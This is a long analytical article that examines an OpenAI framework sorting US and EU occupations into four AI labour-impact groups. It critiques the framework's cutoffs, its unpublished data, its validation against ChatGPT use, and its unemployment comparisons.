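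The exception could also affect the comparison between the two regions. The higher automation risk group covers 18% of jobs in the United States and 14% in Europe, while the reorganization group covers 24% and 27%. Richmond attributes these differences to Europe's mix of occupations. But if OpenAI moved occupations with small declines into the reorganization group only in the EU version, that would shift the percentages in the same direction. Richmond doesn't say whether the European percentages include the exception, or how many jobs it affects.

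### Three examples from the EU version

Richmond publishes eight example occupations in the EU version, each with a human necessity category, a rough level of demand elasticity and a short interpretation. The examples don't include exposure scores or net employment effects, so readers have to infer part of how the rule sorts each occupation.

Customer service representatives are in the residual category and have a demand elasticity of about 1. Richmond interprets this as "greater automation pressure", which implies exposure of at least 50% and a net effect that isn't positive. But with an elasticity of 1, the net effect should be close to zero, and the descriptions of the rule disagree about that case.

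Suppose customer service representatives have a hypothetical exposure of 90% and only price affects demand. If the whole labor saving reaches customers as a lower price, the simplified formula gives a net effect of exactly zero, and the occupation is at higher automation risk under both European descriptions. If 97% of the saving reaches customers, the effect is about −0.3%, and the occupation falls in the reorganization group under the EU chart text. If 90% reaches them, the effect is −0.9%, and the occupation returns to higher automation risk.

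Travel agents are also in the residual category, but demand for their work is elastic. Richmond's interpretation that "lower prices expand demand" suggests they belong in the growth group. That requires demand to expand enough to outweigh the labor saved, because lower prices expand demand for almost every occupation, including those that shrink. The missing net employment effect would show whether it does.

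Secondary-school literature teachers are in the relational category and have inelastic demand, so if their exposure is high, AI would probably reduce the number needed, which would put them in the reorganization group. If their exposure is below 50%, they would be in the "less immediate change" group. Richmond writes that "human delivery remains central", but that doesn't determine which of the two groups they belong in, because the exposure test doesn't measure human necessity.

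Accounts of the US results disagree about teachers in this way. Axios lists them under "less immediate change", while OpenAI names them in the April web article as a plausible example of an occupation that will reorganize. If AI would reduce the number of teachers needed, the rule can produce both placements only with different exposure scores or cutoffs.

### How small changes move an occupation

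Each invented occupation below is close to one of the boundaries. The event scheduler's work doesn't require a person, and the occupation has a net employment effect of −2%. The catalog translator's work doesn't require a person either, and the occupation has 80% exposure and a demand elasticity of 1.2. The estate appraiser has 70% exposure and a net employment effect of −2%.

| Occupation | What changes | Group before | Group after |
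|---|---|---|---|
| Event scheduler | Exposed tasks take 20.5 hours of a 40-hour week, not 19.5 | Less immediate change | Higher automation risk |
| Catalog translator | 80% of the labor saving reaches customers, not 85% | Grow with AI | Will reorganize (EU chart text) or higher automation risk (EU appendix) |
| Estate appraiser | The appraiser's signature no longer counts as an accountability requirement | Will reorganize | Higher automation risk |

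One more hour of exposed work a week raises the event scheduler's exposure from 48.75% to 51.25%. That moves the occupation from the group with the least immediate pressure to the group with the most, skipping the groups in between, because the scheduler's low necessity and weak demand count only above the cutoff. Estimates of task time can easily be wrong by an hour a week.

For the catalog translator, the net employment effect falls from about +0.2% to −0.3%. If the share of the saving that reaches customers fell again, to 75%, the effect would be −0.8%, and the translator would be at higher automation risk under either European description. That share is unmeasured, and a drop of 10 percentage points in it could move the translator through three groups.

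The only change in the estate appraiser's case is GPT-5.4's judgment about what a signature means. Without an error rate for these judgments, it is hard to say how often such changes would occur if someone reran the procedure.

An occupation's group matters because Richmond recommends different policies for each. For jobs at higher automation risk, it recommends early-warning systems, retraining and help with moving to other work. For jobs that will reorganize, it recommends a focus on staffing standards and professional guidance, and for those with less immediate change, better measurement and monitoring. Event schedulers could miss out on retraining because of one hour in an estimate. Any rule with cutoffs has borderline cases, and four groups are easier for policymakers to use than three separate scores, but OpenAI could reduce the problem by publishing each occupation's scores, or at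 least by marking the occupations close to a boundary.

### The meaning of "less immediate change"

OpenAI also gives different accounts of the largest group. In the flowchart, occupations enter this group only because they have low exposure. The April web article similarly describes jobs such as roofing and plumbing, whose core work has relatively low exposure to language-based AI.

Richmond's written definition in the US report is broader, covering occupations for which exposure, necessity and elasticity do "not yet point clearly to one dominant near-term outcome". A highly exposed occupation with very uncertain demand would fit it. If that occupation doesn't need a person, it would also fit the definition of higher automation risk, because that group's definition includes ambiguous demand.

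In the EU version's introduction, Richmond instead writes that the group faces less change either because AI can do less of the work or because physical tasks, regulation or other constraints limit substitution. But under the EU cutoffs, a highly exposed occupation can't fall in this group, whatever its constraints. It would be classed as one that will either grow or reorganize.

The results fit the flowchart best, since the average exposure of the US group is only 27.4%. The group could still include some highly exposed occupations whose outcome was unclear. Workers can't tell from the group's name whether AI can't do much of their work yet or whether its effect on their job is unclear, though the first would be more reassuring.

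### The roles of ChatGPT use and demand elasticity

In the US report's methodology appendix, Richmond writes that observed exposure "defines the scale of possible change" and that OpenAI used the combined measures to sort occupations. Observed exposure is the appendix's name for realized exposure, the share of task time that is theoretically exposed and also shows up in ChatGPT use. Read literally, Richmond's description means an occupation could be placed in "less immediate change" because few people use ChatGPT for its tasks, even if AI could do most of them. However, the flowchart has no step for actual use.

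OpenAI can't have applied the 37.5% cutoff to realized exposure. If it had, the three groups above the cutoff would each average at least 37.5%, but the highest published group average is 23.8%. The European version also suggests that ChatGPT use is only a check on the groups. Richmond sorts European occupations without considering ChatGPT use, and notes that the EU version, unlike the US one, doesn't validate its groups against actual use.

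OpenAI reports that people use ChatGPT more for the work of occupations at higher automation risk, and treats this as support for the framework. If high ChatGPT use had helped in some other way to put occupations in the higher-risk group, the finding would partly reflect how OpenAI built the group.

Demand elasticity is prominent in both reports, but the European rule doesn't use it directly. The conditions in the EU appendix cover only exposure, the net employment effect and human necessity. Elasticity can therefore change an occupation's group only if it influenced the model's estimate of the net effect, and it is unclear from the appendix whether it did.

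### What OpenAI hasn't published

As of early December 2026, OpenAI did not appear to have published the technical appendix that Richmond promised in the US report, or a file showing which group each of the 921 occupations is in. Neither the April web article nor OpenAI's *Mapping Europe’s AI Workforce Opportunity* (2026), which introduced the EU version in June, mentions such a file.

The ChatGPT usage data that OpenAI released in October don't fill this gap. The download page, *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), doesn't mention the jobs framework, although Richmond is a coauthor. OpenAI's guide to the first version of the data describes 16 files covering, for example, the share of messages by topic, age group and type of work activity. None contains exposure scores, human necessity labels, elasticities or groups for occupations.

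The guide includes the full prompts that OpenAI used to classify ChatGPT messages, such as the one for deciding whether a message relates to work. Similar documentation for the framework would let researchers run the human necessity and demand estimates themselves. The table shows which materials are available now and which ones researchers would still need to reproduce the US classification.

| Part of the rule | Published | Missing |
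|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The 2023 task labels and O*NET's task lists | Which version of the labels OpenAI used, how it added them up, the time weights, and the meaning of "strongly AI-applicable" |
| Net employment effect | A general description and a chart naming a few occupations | The prompt, the exact model and the estimates |
| Human necessity | Definitions of the categories and their order of priority | The prompt or rules, and the labels |
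| Cutoffs | Two lines on a chart | Confirmation of the exact values, and the treatment of effects close to zero |
| Results | Four percentages and some example occupations | The group of each occupation |

Without a list of the occupations in each group, even a researcher who guessed everything else correctly could not confirm that their classification matched OpenAI's. Many different classifications could produce the same four percentages, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out.

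Richmond calls the EU version "a reproducible European benchmark", but that version doesn't include the prompts, run dates and other records needed to reproduce its estimates. It states the cutoffs more clearly than the US report does, so a researcher with the scores could apply most of the rule. However, the scores aren't public.

The EU version includes one robustness test. OpenAI replaced its estimates of how Finnish jobs divide among detailed occupations with official counts, and no group's share changed by more than 0.85 percentage points. This supports the job counts, but each occupation stayed in its original group, so it did not test the rule. OpenAI could test the rule with scores it already has by moving the exposure cutoff between 37.5% and 50%, applying and removing the exception for small declines, and reporting how many jobs change groups each time.

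## How many jobs and which occupations fall in each group

The framework predicts little near-term change for almost half of American jobs. The smallest of its four groups is the one AI might help to grow. OpenAI publishes only a percentage of jobs for each group. The job counts below come from multiplying those percentages by two of OpenAI's conflicting job totals, so they are not OpenAI's own figures.

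| Group | Share of jobs | Jobs if the total is 147.9 million | Jobs if the total is 153.7 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | 26.6 million | 27.7 million |
| Will reorganize | 24% | 35.5 million | 36.9 million |
| Grow with AI | 12% | 17.7 million | 18.4 million |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 68.0 million | 70.7 million |

Rounding adds some uncertainty too. A share rounded to 18% could be anything from 17.5% to 18.5%, or 25.9 to 27.4 million jobs using the lower total.

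Richmond gives the share for the group that will reorganize as 24% in the flowchart and the key takeaways, but as 25% in a later passage, where the four shares add up to 101%. The exact share is probably close to 24.5% and was rounded down in one place and up in the other.

These figures are shares of jobs, and Richmond doesn't say how many of the 921 occupations are in each group. In the National Review, Strain mistakenly reports that "12 percent of occupations" could see employment increase, but the figure is 12% of jobs.

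### The occupations named for each group

Without a full list, readers have to rely on examples. Most come from two news articles published on April 16 and 17 and from OpenAI's web article of April 25.

| Group | Axios | Kollmeyer | OpenAI, web article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | Data entry, bookkeeping, customer service | Administrative support, data entry, bookkeeping, editing, customer service | Data-entry clerks, telemarketers, proofreaders, some bookkeeping and administrative roles |
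| Will reorganize | Human resources specialists | Legal services, accountants, financial analysts, technical writers | Lawyers, accountants, software developers, financial analysts, teachers |
| Grow with AI | Software developers | Software engineering, graphic design, creative arts | Tutors, mental-health counselors, personal financial advisers, some health-care professionals |
| Less immediate change | Teachers, home-health aides | Healthcare, skilled trades, education, hospitality | Electricians, plumbers, roofers, construction laborers, many food-service workers |

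The US report mostly names occupations to illustrate a single measure, such as firefighters for inelastic demand. Its chart of exposure and employment effects also labels 13 occupations, including janitors, cashiers and truck drivers, but the text doesn't discuss each one. The news articles mention human resources specialists and technical writers, but Richmond's text doesn't. OpenAI may have given the journalists more detail than it published.

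The web article is more cautious about its examples, saying that the higher-risk group "could include" certain occupations and calling its examples for the reorganization group "plausible". The examples for each group may be illustrations that were not checked against the framework's classifications.

All three sources put data entry and bookkeeping at higher automation risk. Kollmeyer and OpenAI also agree about lawyers, accountants, financial analysts and the skilled trades. But OpenAI and the news articles give entirely different examples of occupations that grow with AI. Both sets could be right, because the group is large. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 2.3 million software developers, graphic designers, tutors and personal financial advisers in May 2025, about an eighth of the group, so the examples leave out most of the jobs that might grow.

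Some placements are hard to explain even where the sources don't contradict each other. Kollmeyer puts editing in the group at higher automation risk but technical writers in the group that will reorganize. Under the rule, these two groups differ only in whether the work still needs a person, and neither editors nor technical writers need a license or have to be physically present. GPT-5.4 may have classified technical writers as accountable for the accuracy of instructions. Or OpenAI may have applied the EU version's exception for small employment declines to the US version too, which would put technical writers in the reorganizing group without a finding that the work needs a person.

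Human resources specialists raise a similar question. Axios says they will reorganize, so GPT-5.4 presumably rated the job as needing a person. But in the EU version, Richmond finds no such requirement for employment agents, even though their decisions "can affect pay, classification, and workplace rights". Both occupations involve matching people to jobs and following employment law, though they aren't identical and Richmond re-estimated human necessity for Europe. The United States had 912,430 human resources specialists in May 2025, so treating them like European employment agents would move about 0.6% of US jobs into the higher-risk group.

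### Software developers

Axios and Kollmeyer put software developers in the growth group, while OpenAI's web article puts them in the reorganization group. Both groups require high exposure, so the disagreement is about the flowchart's second question, whether AI would reduce the number of workers needed.

The US report points toward growth in developer employment. Richmond lists developers among the occupations with the most elastic demand, and calls occupations with higher elasticity "the clearest candidates for scale effects". Suppose the elasticity is 1.5, a guess within the range of Richmond's chart. Under the simplified formula from earlier, developer employment grows if more than two-thirds of the labor saving reaches customers as lower prices.

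That condition is hard to apply to developers because many of them don't make software for sale. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, only 10% work for software publishers, while 11% work in finance and insurance and 8% in manufacturing. A bank that can build software more cheaply won't necessarily charge its customers less. It might instead start projects that used to cost too much, or employ fewer developers.

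If AI reduced the number of developers needed, they would join the group that will reorganize only if the work also needed a person. Developers have no general licensing requirement, and their work isn't physical. Richmond mentions two less exposed tasks, training users and meeting with management, but adds that AI can now do these in some formats. The web article's placement therefore makes sense only if accountability counts as a need for a person, and the article does say that clients and institutions need people to "take responsibility for decisions". Otherwise, the rule would put developers at higher automation risk, which none of the three sources suggests.

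The best evidence about the actual classification is a survey in OpenAI's newsletter *AI at Work, Spring 2026* (2026), which suggests that software developers are in the growth group. OpenAI sorted 5,060 respondents into the framework's four groups by occupation, and one in three people in the growth group worked in "technology-related fields". If the survey is representative, that is about 5.9 million of the group's 17.7 million jobs. All computer and mathematical occupations had only 5.3 million jobs in May 2025, or 3.6 million without software developers, so one in three would be hard to reach if developers were in another group.

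This isn't conclusive, since the survey may have reached too many technology workers, and the phrase could include salespeople at software companies. But it is consistent with both news articles and with Richmond's comments on elasticity, so the web article is probably wrong. In the same survey, 51% of people in the growth group were concerned that AI may reduce the need for people in their roles, more than in any other group. OpenAI thinks this is partly because these workers use AI more and partly because of layoffs in technology.

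The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of developers to grow by 10% between 2025 and 2035, compared with 3% for all occupations. That projection includes demand from every source, such as new connected devices and spending on security, while the framework covers only what happens when AI makes workers more productive. Employment could rise by 10% even if AI reduced its growth, so the projection doesn't settle how AI will affect developer employment.

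### Teachers

Axios puts teachers in the group with less immediate change, and Kollmeyer says the same of education as a whole. OpenAI's web article instead lists teachers among the jobs that will reorganize. Which group they fall in depends on their exposure to AI, as it does for literature teachers in the EU version.

Demand for teaching is inelastic by Richmond's estimates, and the work clearly needs a person, so a highly exposed teaching occupation has to go into the group that will reorganize. In *Kindergarten and Elementary School Teachers*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment to depend on enrollment and on state and local budgets, which gives some support for a low elasticity.

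Richmond leans toward rating teachers as highly exposed, citing them as an example of how an "AI-exposed occupation may still remain human-led" and saying they may face high exposure in lesson planning. But the Bureau's list of typical duties also includes instructing a class, observing students, enforcing rules and supervising children at lunch and recess, none of which a language model can speed up much.

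A teacher who spends 16 of 40 working hours planning lessons, grading and writing to parents would have 40% exposure if all of that time counted as exposed. That is above the 37.5% line on the US chart but below the 50% cutoff in the EU version. The comparison is rough because the US chart counts only "strongly AI-applicable" time, but it shows how teachers could fall in either group even if both versions describe their work the same way.

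Both placements could also be partly right. The government's classification treats kindergarten, elementary, middle school, secondary and special education teachers as separate occupations, and divides college teachers by subject. A secondary school teacher who grades many essays probably has higher exposure than a preschool teacher, so the framework may divide teachers between the two groups.

The table estimates how much the headline shares would change if an entire occupation moved to another group. It uses the May 2025 survey, which counted 155.5 million jobs.

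| Occupation that moves into "will reorganize" | Jobs | Share of all jobs | Group it leaves | "Will reorganize" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1.69 million | 1.1% | Grow with AI: 12% to 10.9% | 24% to 25.1% |
| Preschool to secondary teachers, including special education | 4.37 million | 2.8% | Less immediate change: 46% to 43.2% | 24% to 26.8% |
| The same teachers plus college teachers | 5.74 million | 3.7% | Less immediate change: 46% to 42.3% | 24% to 27.7% |

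The Bureau's occupational profiles give slightly higher counts, such as 1.72 million software developers, but the difference is only about 2%.

The starting shares assume the news articles are right that developers belong in the growth group and schoolteachers in the group with less immediate change. Following the web article instead would move about 6 million workers and raise the reorganization group's share to almost 28%. Moving developers would remove about 9% of the growth group's jobs and its best-known example, but would not change the group's share by much.

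### Health professionals

Kollmeyer puts healthcare in the group with less immediate change, and Axios puts home-health aides there too. OpenAI's web article lists "some health-care professionals" and mental-health counselors among the occupations that could grow. Yet the US report's appendix says health and care occupations tend to get lower elasticity estimates, which makes growth less likely.

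The statements can be consistent because healthcare includes both very physical jobs and jobs with a lot of paperwork. The framework considers exposure first. An aide who helps people bathe and dress is likely to fall below the exposure cutoff, in which case demand doesn't affect how the job is classed. For health jobs above the cutoff, the net employment effect determines whether they are classed as growing or reorganizing.

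Among the health workers Richmond names, physical therapists are the most plausible candidates for growth. The report describes demand for their work as "somewhat elastic", an exception to the general pattern. Nurses are poor candidates because the EU version rates demand for their work as inelastic. If that also holds in the United States, the country's 3.4 million registered nurses would fall in the group expected to reorganize if their exposure is high, or the group expected to see less immediate change if it is low.

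Even with an elasticity below 1, a health occupation could grow if shorter waits or easier access brought in enough extra patients. The web article appears to refer to something like this when it suggests that clinicians supported by AI might provide more follow-up care.

The web article's argument about cost applies less clearly to patients with insurance. According to the article, lower costs should make expensive services affordable, but OpenAI told its model to keep elasticity closer to zero where insurance reimbursement limits demand. A counselor whose clients pay for their own sessions could get many more clients by charging less, but one whose clients pay a fixed copayment might not, because the insurer would keep the saving. The framework gives both counselors the same elasticity.

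The phrase "some health-care professionals" is vague, so the number of workers it covers is hard to estimate. Healthcare practitioners and technicians held 9.8 million jobs in May 2025, more than half as many as the growth group. Excluding nurses leaves about 6.4 million, and OpenAI doesn't say how many of these workers it expects to benefit.

### The European shares

The EU version has almost the same shares as the US version in two groups and different ones in the other two.

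| Group | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk (EU: higher automation potential) | 18% | 14% |
| Will reorganize | 24% | 27% |
| Grow with AI | 12% | 12% |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 47% |

To calculate the European shares, Richmond needed the number of people working in each of the 2,609 occupations. The 2025 figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, give totals only for broad groups, such as "teaching professionals", so Richmond used American employment to divide each total among the detailed occupations.

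First, OpenAI divides the jobs in each American occupation among the European occupations that match it. Exact matches get a weight of 1, and looser ones get 0.9, 0.8 or 0.7. If an American occupation with 100,000 jobs has one exact match and one weighted 0.7, about 58,800 jobs go to the exact match and 41,200 to the other. European occupations with no link get equal weights within their group.

Next, OpenAI adds up these jobs within each broad group and calculates the share in each of the framework's categories. It assumes these shares are the same in every EU country. Suppose a broad group has 300,000 jobs that will reorganize and 100,000 with higher automation potential. A country with 2 million workers in that group would then have an estimated 1.5 million in jobs that will reorganize and 500,000 in jobs with higher automation potential.

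The country results therefore reflect only how many people work in each broad occupational group. The method can't show any differences between the kinds of work clerks do in Germany and Romania. The results still vary a lot between countries. In Luxembourg, 25% of employment is in occupations with less immediate change and 22% is in occupations that may grow, compared with 59% and 11% in Romania.

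Dividing the totals this way probably isn't the main reason Europe's shares differ from those of the United States. When OpenAI ran a test with official Finnish job counts, every group's share changed by less than one percentage point, while the higher-risk group's share differs by four points between Europe and the United States. But the test covered only one of 27 countries, and it still used the American split within Finland's more detailed categories.

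Richmond says the gap "reflects the region's occupational mix". Compared with the United States, Europe has a larger share of workers in manufacturing, skilled trades, transport, care, education and public services, and a smaller share in management, sales and business services that firms can deliver online.

This may partly explain the difference, but it doesn't fit the pattern very well. More physical work in Europe should mainly enlarge Europe's group with less immediate change, and more online services in the United States should mainly enlarge the American growth group. But each group's share is nearly the same in both places. The difference is almost entirely in how the remaining jobs, 42% in the United States and 41% in Europe, divide between higher automation risk and reorganization.

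The country figures also raise doubts about the role of manufacturing. Germany and Italy, the EU's two largest manufacturing economies, have some of the highest shares of jobs with higher automation potential, at 17% and 16%. Germany's results are closer to the US results than to those of many other EU countries.

Human necessity is the main factor separating jobs at higher automation risk from those that will reorganize, and Richmond re-estimated it for Europe. If the new procedure classified slightly more jobs as requiring a person, the European results would show fewer jobs at higher risk and more that will reorganize, even if both economies had the same mix of jobs. The exception for small employment declines could have the same effect.

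Other differences make the comparison less exact. Richmond re-estimated demand and used a 50% exposure cutoff instead of the 15-hour line. The Eurostat data include self-employed people and farmers, whom the American survey mostly leaves out, and many of them do physical work with low exposure.

OpenAI could measure the effect of occupational mix by applying the American classifications to European employment. Any difference between those results and the US shares would come from the mix, and the rest of the difference between the US and European shares would come from the new estimates and rules. Richmond writes that the analysis compares classifications carried over from the United States with those made for Europe, so OpenAI appears to have most of what it needs, but it has published only the shares based on the European classifications.

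## Checking the groups against ChatGPT use and unemployment

OpenAI compares the finished groups with current data on how much people use ChatGPT for each group's tasks and how unemployment has changed in each group. Richmond treats the usage data as validation of the framework. The unemployment data support the framework less, because unemployment has risen most in the group where OpenAI expects the least change.

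### How OpenAI measures realized exposure

OpenAI calculates realized exposure from work-related conversations on consumer ChatGPT accounts from the second half of 2025. It links each conversation to a category of O*NET tasks, then compares each task's share of ChatGPT use with its estimated share of all the hours Americans work. A task counts as half realized if its share of use is half its share of working hours, and as fully realized if the two shares are equal. OpenAI caps the measure there so that heavy use for one task can't make up for a lack of use elsewhere.

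Richmond describes this in words, which amount to the following formula:

Realized exposure = sum over exposed tasks of (share of the occupation's time × usage ratio)

The usage ratio is the task's share of ChatGPT use divided by its share of US working hours, with a maximum of 1.

The desk-heavy insurance adjuster from the earlier example spends 8 of 40 hours writing claim reports, which adds 20 percentage points to the adjuster's theoretical exposure. The table shows what this task would add to realized exposure at different levels of ChatGPT use, assuming that writing such reports takes up 0.2% of all US working hours. All the figures are invented.

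| Task's share of work-related ChatGPT use | Usage ratio before the cap | Usage ratio after the cap | Points added to realized exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.2% | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.8% | 4 | 1 | 20 |

The ratio compares a task's share of ChatGPT conversations with its share of the country's working hours, so it doesn't measure how much people use AI. If only a thousand people in the country used ChatGPT, but they divided their conversations among tasks in the same proportions as the country divides its working hours, every exposed task would count as "fully realized." If everyone doubled their use for every task, no score would change. A realized exposure of 20% therefore doesn't mean that workers use AI for 20% of their time. Richmond plans to index later updates to the 2025 level so that they can show growth.

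Conversations are also an awkward thing to compare with hours. One conversation may replace an afternoon of analysis, while another fixes a comma.

The data cover only consumer ChatGPT accounts, so they leave out other companies' chatbots and any software that calls a model directly. A company that automates its customer service would normally use such software, so the measure may miss some of the use that matters most for jobs.

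### Use in the four groups

The exposure figures below are Richmond's. The last two columns are calculated from them.

| Group | Theoretical exposure | Realized exposure | Realized as a share of theoretical | Realized exposure if use were equally common for all exposed work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 90.0% | 23.8% | 26% | 22.7% |
| Grow with AI | 72.4% | 22.7% | 31% | 18.3% |
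| Will reorganize | 67.1% | 14.9% | 22% | 16.9% |
| Less immediate change | 27.4% | 6.4% | 23% | 6.9% |

Richmond emphasizes that jobs at higher automation risk have both the most use and the largest gap between possible and actual use, at 66.2 percentage points. Both are true, but a group with 90% exposure can have more use and a larger gap than a group with less exposure. As a share of possible use, actual use is highest in the growth group.

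Weighting the groups by their shares of jobs gives an average realized exposure of about 13.5%. The measure compares two sets of shares that each add up to 100%, so if OpenAI applied it as described, only about 13.5% of the ChatGPT use counts toward the scores. The rest is either beyond the cap or for tasks that the 2023 raters marked as unexposed. People seem to use ChatGPT very heavily for a limited range of work tasks, and the cap removes most of that use from the results.

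### The "3x" claim

OpenAI's most prominent finding about ChatGPT use is that it is "about 3x" higher for jobs at higher automation risk, but its documents use different comparison groups. Richmond's key takeaways compare these jobs with "jobs facing less immediate pressure", while OpenAI's web article compares them with use "across the workforce more broadly". The published averages give a different multiple for each comparison.

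| Comparison | Realized exposure | How many times as high it is for jobs at higher automation risk |
|---|---|---|
| Less immediate change | 6.4% | 3.7 |
| The other three groups together | 11.3% | 2.1 |
| All jobs | 13.5% | 1.8 |

None of these ratios is three. Richmond most likely meant "3x more" literally, since a value 3.7 times as high is 2.7 times higher, which rounds to three. OpenAI may also have used unpublished data from before the cap. Either way, the web article's version doesn't fit the published figures, because use is only about 1.8 times as high as in the whole workforce.

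Most of the difference in ChatGPT use reflects theoretical exposure, which is 3.3 times as high for jobs at higher automation risk as for jobs with less immediate change. Richmond writes that the difference in use holds "even when AI can perform similar tasks in less affected jobs," but the averages offer little support for this. By OpenAI's measure, people use ChatGPT for 26% of what is possible in the higher-risk jobs and 23% in the jobs with less immediate change, so use relative to exposure is only about 13% higher.

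### Why use can't confirm the groups

Realized exposure counts only tasks that are theoretically exposed, so an occupation's score can't be higher than its theoretical exposure. OpenAI also used theoretical exposure to choose the occupations in the group with less immediate change. That group was therefore almost certain to have low realized exposure, whether or not the framework is right about the group's future.

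If people used ChatGPT equally often for all exposed work, jobs at higher automation risk would still have 3.3 times the realized exposure of jobs with less immediate change, as the last column of the table of exposure figures shows. The calculation does not use the framework's judgments about human necessity and demand.

Comparing ChatGPT use among the three highly exposed groups should be more informative, because necessity and demand separate them. Use is lower in the group that will reorganize than its exposure would suggest, which fits Richmond's view that the need for a person slows adoption. But use is almost the same for jobs at higher automation risk (23.8%) and jobs that grow with AI (22.7%), even though the framework expects AI to reduce employment in the first group and raise it in the second.

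That doesn't count against the framework, because heavy use is compatible with either outcome. A translator and a software developer may both use AI all day, and what happens to their jobs depends on how customers respond. But this also makes use poor evidence for Richmond's conclusion that exposure alone is "a weak predictor of immediate labor market pressure". To test that conclusion, OpenAI would need to check whether the four groups predict an outcome such as hiring or pay better than exposure alone does.

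### Who is sending the messages

OpenAI matches each conversation to a task, and the task to the occupations whose workers usually do it, without knowing the user's own occupation. If a restaurant owner asks ChatGPT to sort the month's expenses, for example, this counts as use in bookkeeping. The "3x" claim is therefore about the tasks typical of certain jobs, and the people in those jobs may use ChatGPT more or less than it suggests.

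Three months after the framework came out, OpenAI published *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026), a study of how often people ask for help with other occupations' work. The study uses a random sample of more than 800,000 work-related messages from US users. The messages came from individual accounts, but the users had given their role when they signed up for ChatGPT Business, OpenAI's product for workplaces. The study covers eight broad groups of workers: customer experience, design, engineering, finance, human resources, legal, marketing, and sales.

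A model read each message, along with up to nine earlier ones from the same conversation, and chose the O*NET work activity that fit best. Chin and Richmond called an activity generic if it resembled the work of most occupation groups, as writing emails does. They counted a message as cross-occupation if its activity wasn't generic and O*NET didn't link that activity, or a very similar one, to the user's occupation.

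Of the messages, 61.5% were classified as generic, 21.8% as within the user's occupation and 16.8% as cross-occupation. Of the non-generic messages, 43.5% concerned work associated with another occupation. That share was 77% for customer experience workers, 75% for designers and 69% for human resources workers, and the lowest for any group of workers was 28%. Calculating financial data was among the three most common finance tasks in every group outside finance, and troubleshooting computer applications was similarly common outside engineering.

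If the messages behind realized exposure are similar, more than four in ten of the occupation-specific ones count toward an occupation the sender doesn't work in. Generic messages don't help much either, because an email could come from almost any office job. Only about a fifth of all messages are specific to an occupation and come from someone who works in a matching one.

The true share of mismatches could be higher or lower. The eight groups are much broader than the framework's 921 occupations, so a paralegal who asks for help with a lawyer's task would count as staying within legal work. Chin and Richmond also dropped messages about work outside the eight groups, such as healthcare. But O*NET's lists are incomplete, and some cross-occupation messages must concern things that people in the job have always done; many designers, for example, wrote marketing copy long before ChatGPT. The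 study doesn't show what the same people would have done without AI, and its users aren't representative of the US workforce.

Some of bookkeepers' realized exposure therefore probably comes from salespeople and designers using ChatGPT to do their own sums. If customers and colleagues start doing the work themselves, demand for bookkeepers can fall even if no bookkeeper uses ChatGPT. The framework's net employment effect describes a different process, in which bookkeepers become more productive, but realized exposure adds the two together.

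Chin and Richmond acknowledge the broader problem that measures based on existing job descriptions will become less accurate if AI changes who does what. They now have data that could improve the framework's measure. For the eight groups, OpenAI could calculate realized exposure from the messages of people who actually work in them and see how much the scores change.

### Unemployment in the four groups

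For its other check, OpenAI used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. It sorted people with jobs into the four groups by their current occupation and unemployed people by their most recent one, then calculated each group's unemployment rate. The last column is calculated from Richmond's rates.

| Group | First quarter of 2024 | First quarter of 2026 | Change in percentage points | Change relative to the 2024 rate |
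|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 3.3% | 3.6% | +0.3 | +9% |
| Will reorganize | 2.9% | 3.2% | +0.3 | +10% |
| Grow with AI | 3.5% | 3.8% | +0.3 | +9% |
| Less immediate change | 4.5% | 5.1% | +0.6 | +13% |

Unemployment rose most among people in jobs with less immediate change. This is reasonable evidence that AI had not caused mass layoffs in the most exposed occupations by early 2026, because such layoffs should have raised unemployment most among people at higher automation risk.

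The table can't show much more than that, because Richmond gives no margins of error and the groups' increases differ by only 0.3 points. The comparison also can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that affected the labor market over those two years. Construction and restaurant workers tend to have higher unemployment to begin with, and a weaker economy could raise it further regardless of AI. The increases are closer together in relative terms than in absolute terms.

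Unemployment rose equally for jobs at higher automation risk and jobs that grow with AI, so it doesn't yet support the distinction between them. Richmond concludes only that AI's effect on the overall labor market remains hard to identify.

A more basic problem is that unemployment by last occupation misses people who never got into the occupation. For example, an occupation with 1,000,000 workers and 34,000 unemployed people who used to work in it would have an unemployment rate of 3.3%. Suppose 50,000 workers leave for good each year, and employers normally hire 50,000 graduates to replace them. If employers hire only 25,000 this year, employment falls by 2.5%. The other 25,000 graduates aren't counted in the occupation's unemployment rate because they have never worked in it. The rate rises only to 3.4%, because there are fewer workers in the denominator.

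Changes of occupation cause a similar problem. A proofreader who loses a job and finds work in a café counts as an employed café worker. If the café closes, this person counts as unemployed in the café worker's group, not the proofreader's. The unemployment rate also leaves out people who stop looking for work, and people who keep their jobs on lower pay or shorter hours still count as employed. OpenAI's web article acknowledges that AI's effects may appear first in hiring, entry-level opportunities or wages.

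### Anthropic's study of unemployment and hiring

In March 2026, the economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory published a more careful version of the unemployment check, *Labor market impacts of AI*, for OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. They built a measure of "observed exposure", which covers tasks that a language model could speed up and that show enough work-related use of Anthropic's Claude. Fully automated tasks get full weight, and tasks in which AI only assists a person get half.

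OpenAI's measure doesn't make that distinction. Anthropic's data also include calls that software makes directly to Claude. Companies increasingly use such software for the main tasks of customer service representatives, which helps explain why that occupation ranks second in observed exposure, behind computer programmers. Data entry keyers are also near the top, with 67% of their work covered.

Massenkoff and McCrory compared workers in the most exposed quarter with the 30% of workers whose occupations have no observed exposure. They used the same household survey as OpenAI, but with data going back to 2016. They measured how the gap between the two groups' unemployment rates changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This approach, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general slowdown. The average change in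 the gap was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

They also estimated the smallest effect they could detect, which OpenAI did not do, and found it was a difference of about one percentage point. Their method would detect a "Great Recession for white-collar workers" in which unemployment among exposed workers doubled from 3% to 6%, but could miss an increase of half a point. OpenAI compares single quarters instead of averages over several years, so its table is unlikely to be more sensitive, and a difference of 0.3 points between its groups could easily be noise.

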